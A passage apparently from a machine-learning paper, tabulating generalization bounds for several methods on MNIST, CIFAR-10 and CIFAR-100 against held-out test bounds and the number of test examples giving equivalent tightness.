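The last two columns compare each result with a held-out test at $\delta=0.01$. The first of these gives the bound from 10,000 test examples, and the second gives about how many test examples would produce the same bound as the method.

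| Method and data | Network covered | Bound | Test error | Held-out bound | Equivalent test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized posterior, two-class MNIST | randomized | 16.1% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 55 |
| Learned prior, MNIST | randomized | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2,200 |
| Compression (2019), MNIST | compressed | 46% | 1% | 1.3% | 8 |
| Compression (2022), MNIST | compressed | 11.6% | 1% | 1.3% | 50 |
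| Random-subset surrogate, MNIST | original | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 700 |
| Random-subset surrogate, CIFAR-10 | original | 17.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 80 |
| Learned features, MNIST (ResNet-18) | original | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 400 |
| Learned features, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | original | 12.4% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 120 |
| Learned features, CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | original | 44.6% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 33 |

The optimized-posterior bound and the two compression bounds use every training example for both fitting and evaluation. They relate the test error to a property of the network, either the size of a region of low-error weights or the length of the network's description. On MNIST, the best of them are about as tight as a bound computed from 50 test examples. The methods with tighter MNIST bounds all withhold some labelled examples when fitting the prior, the surrogate or the fold network.
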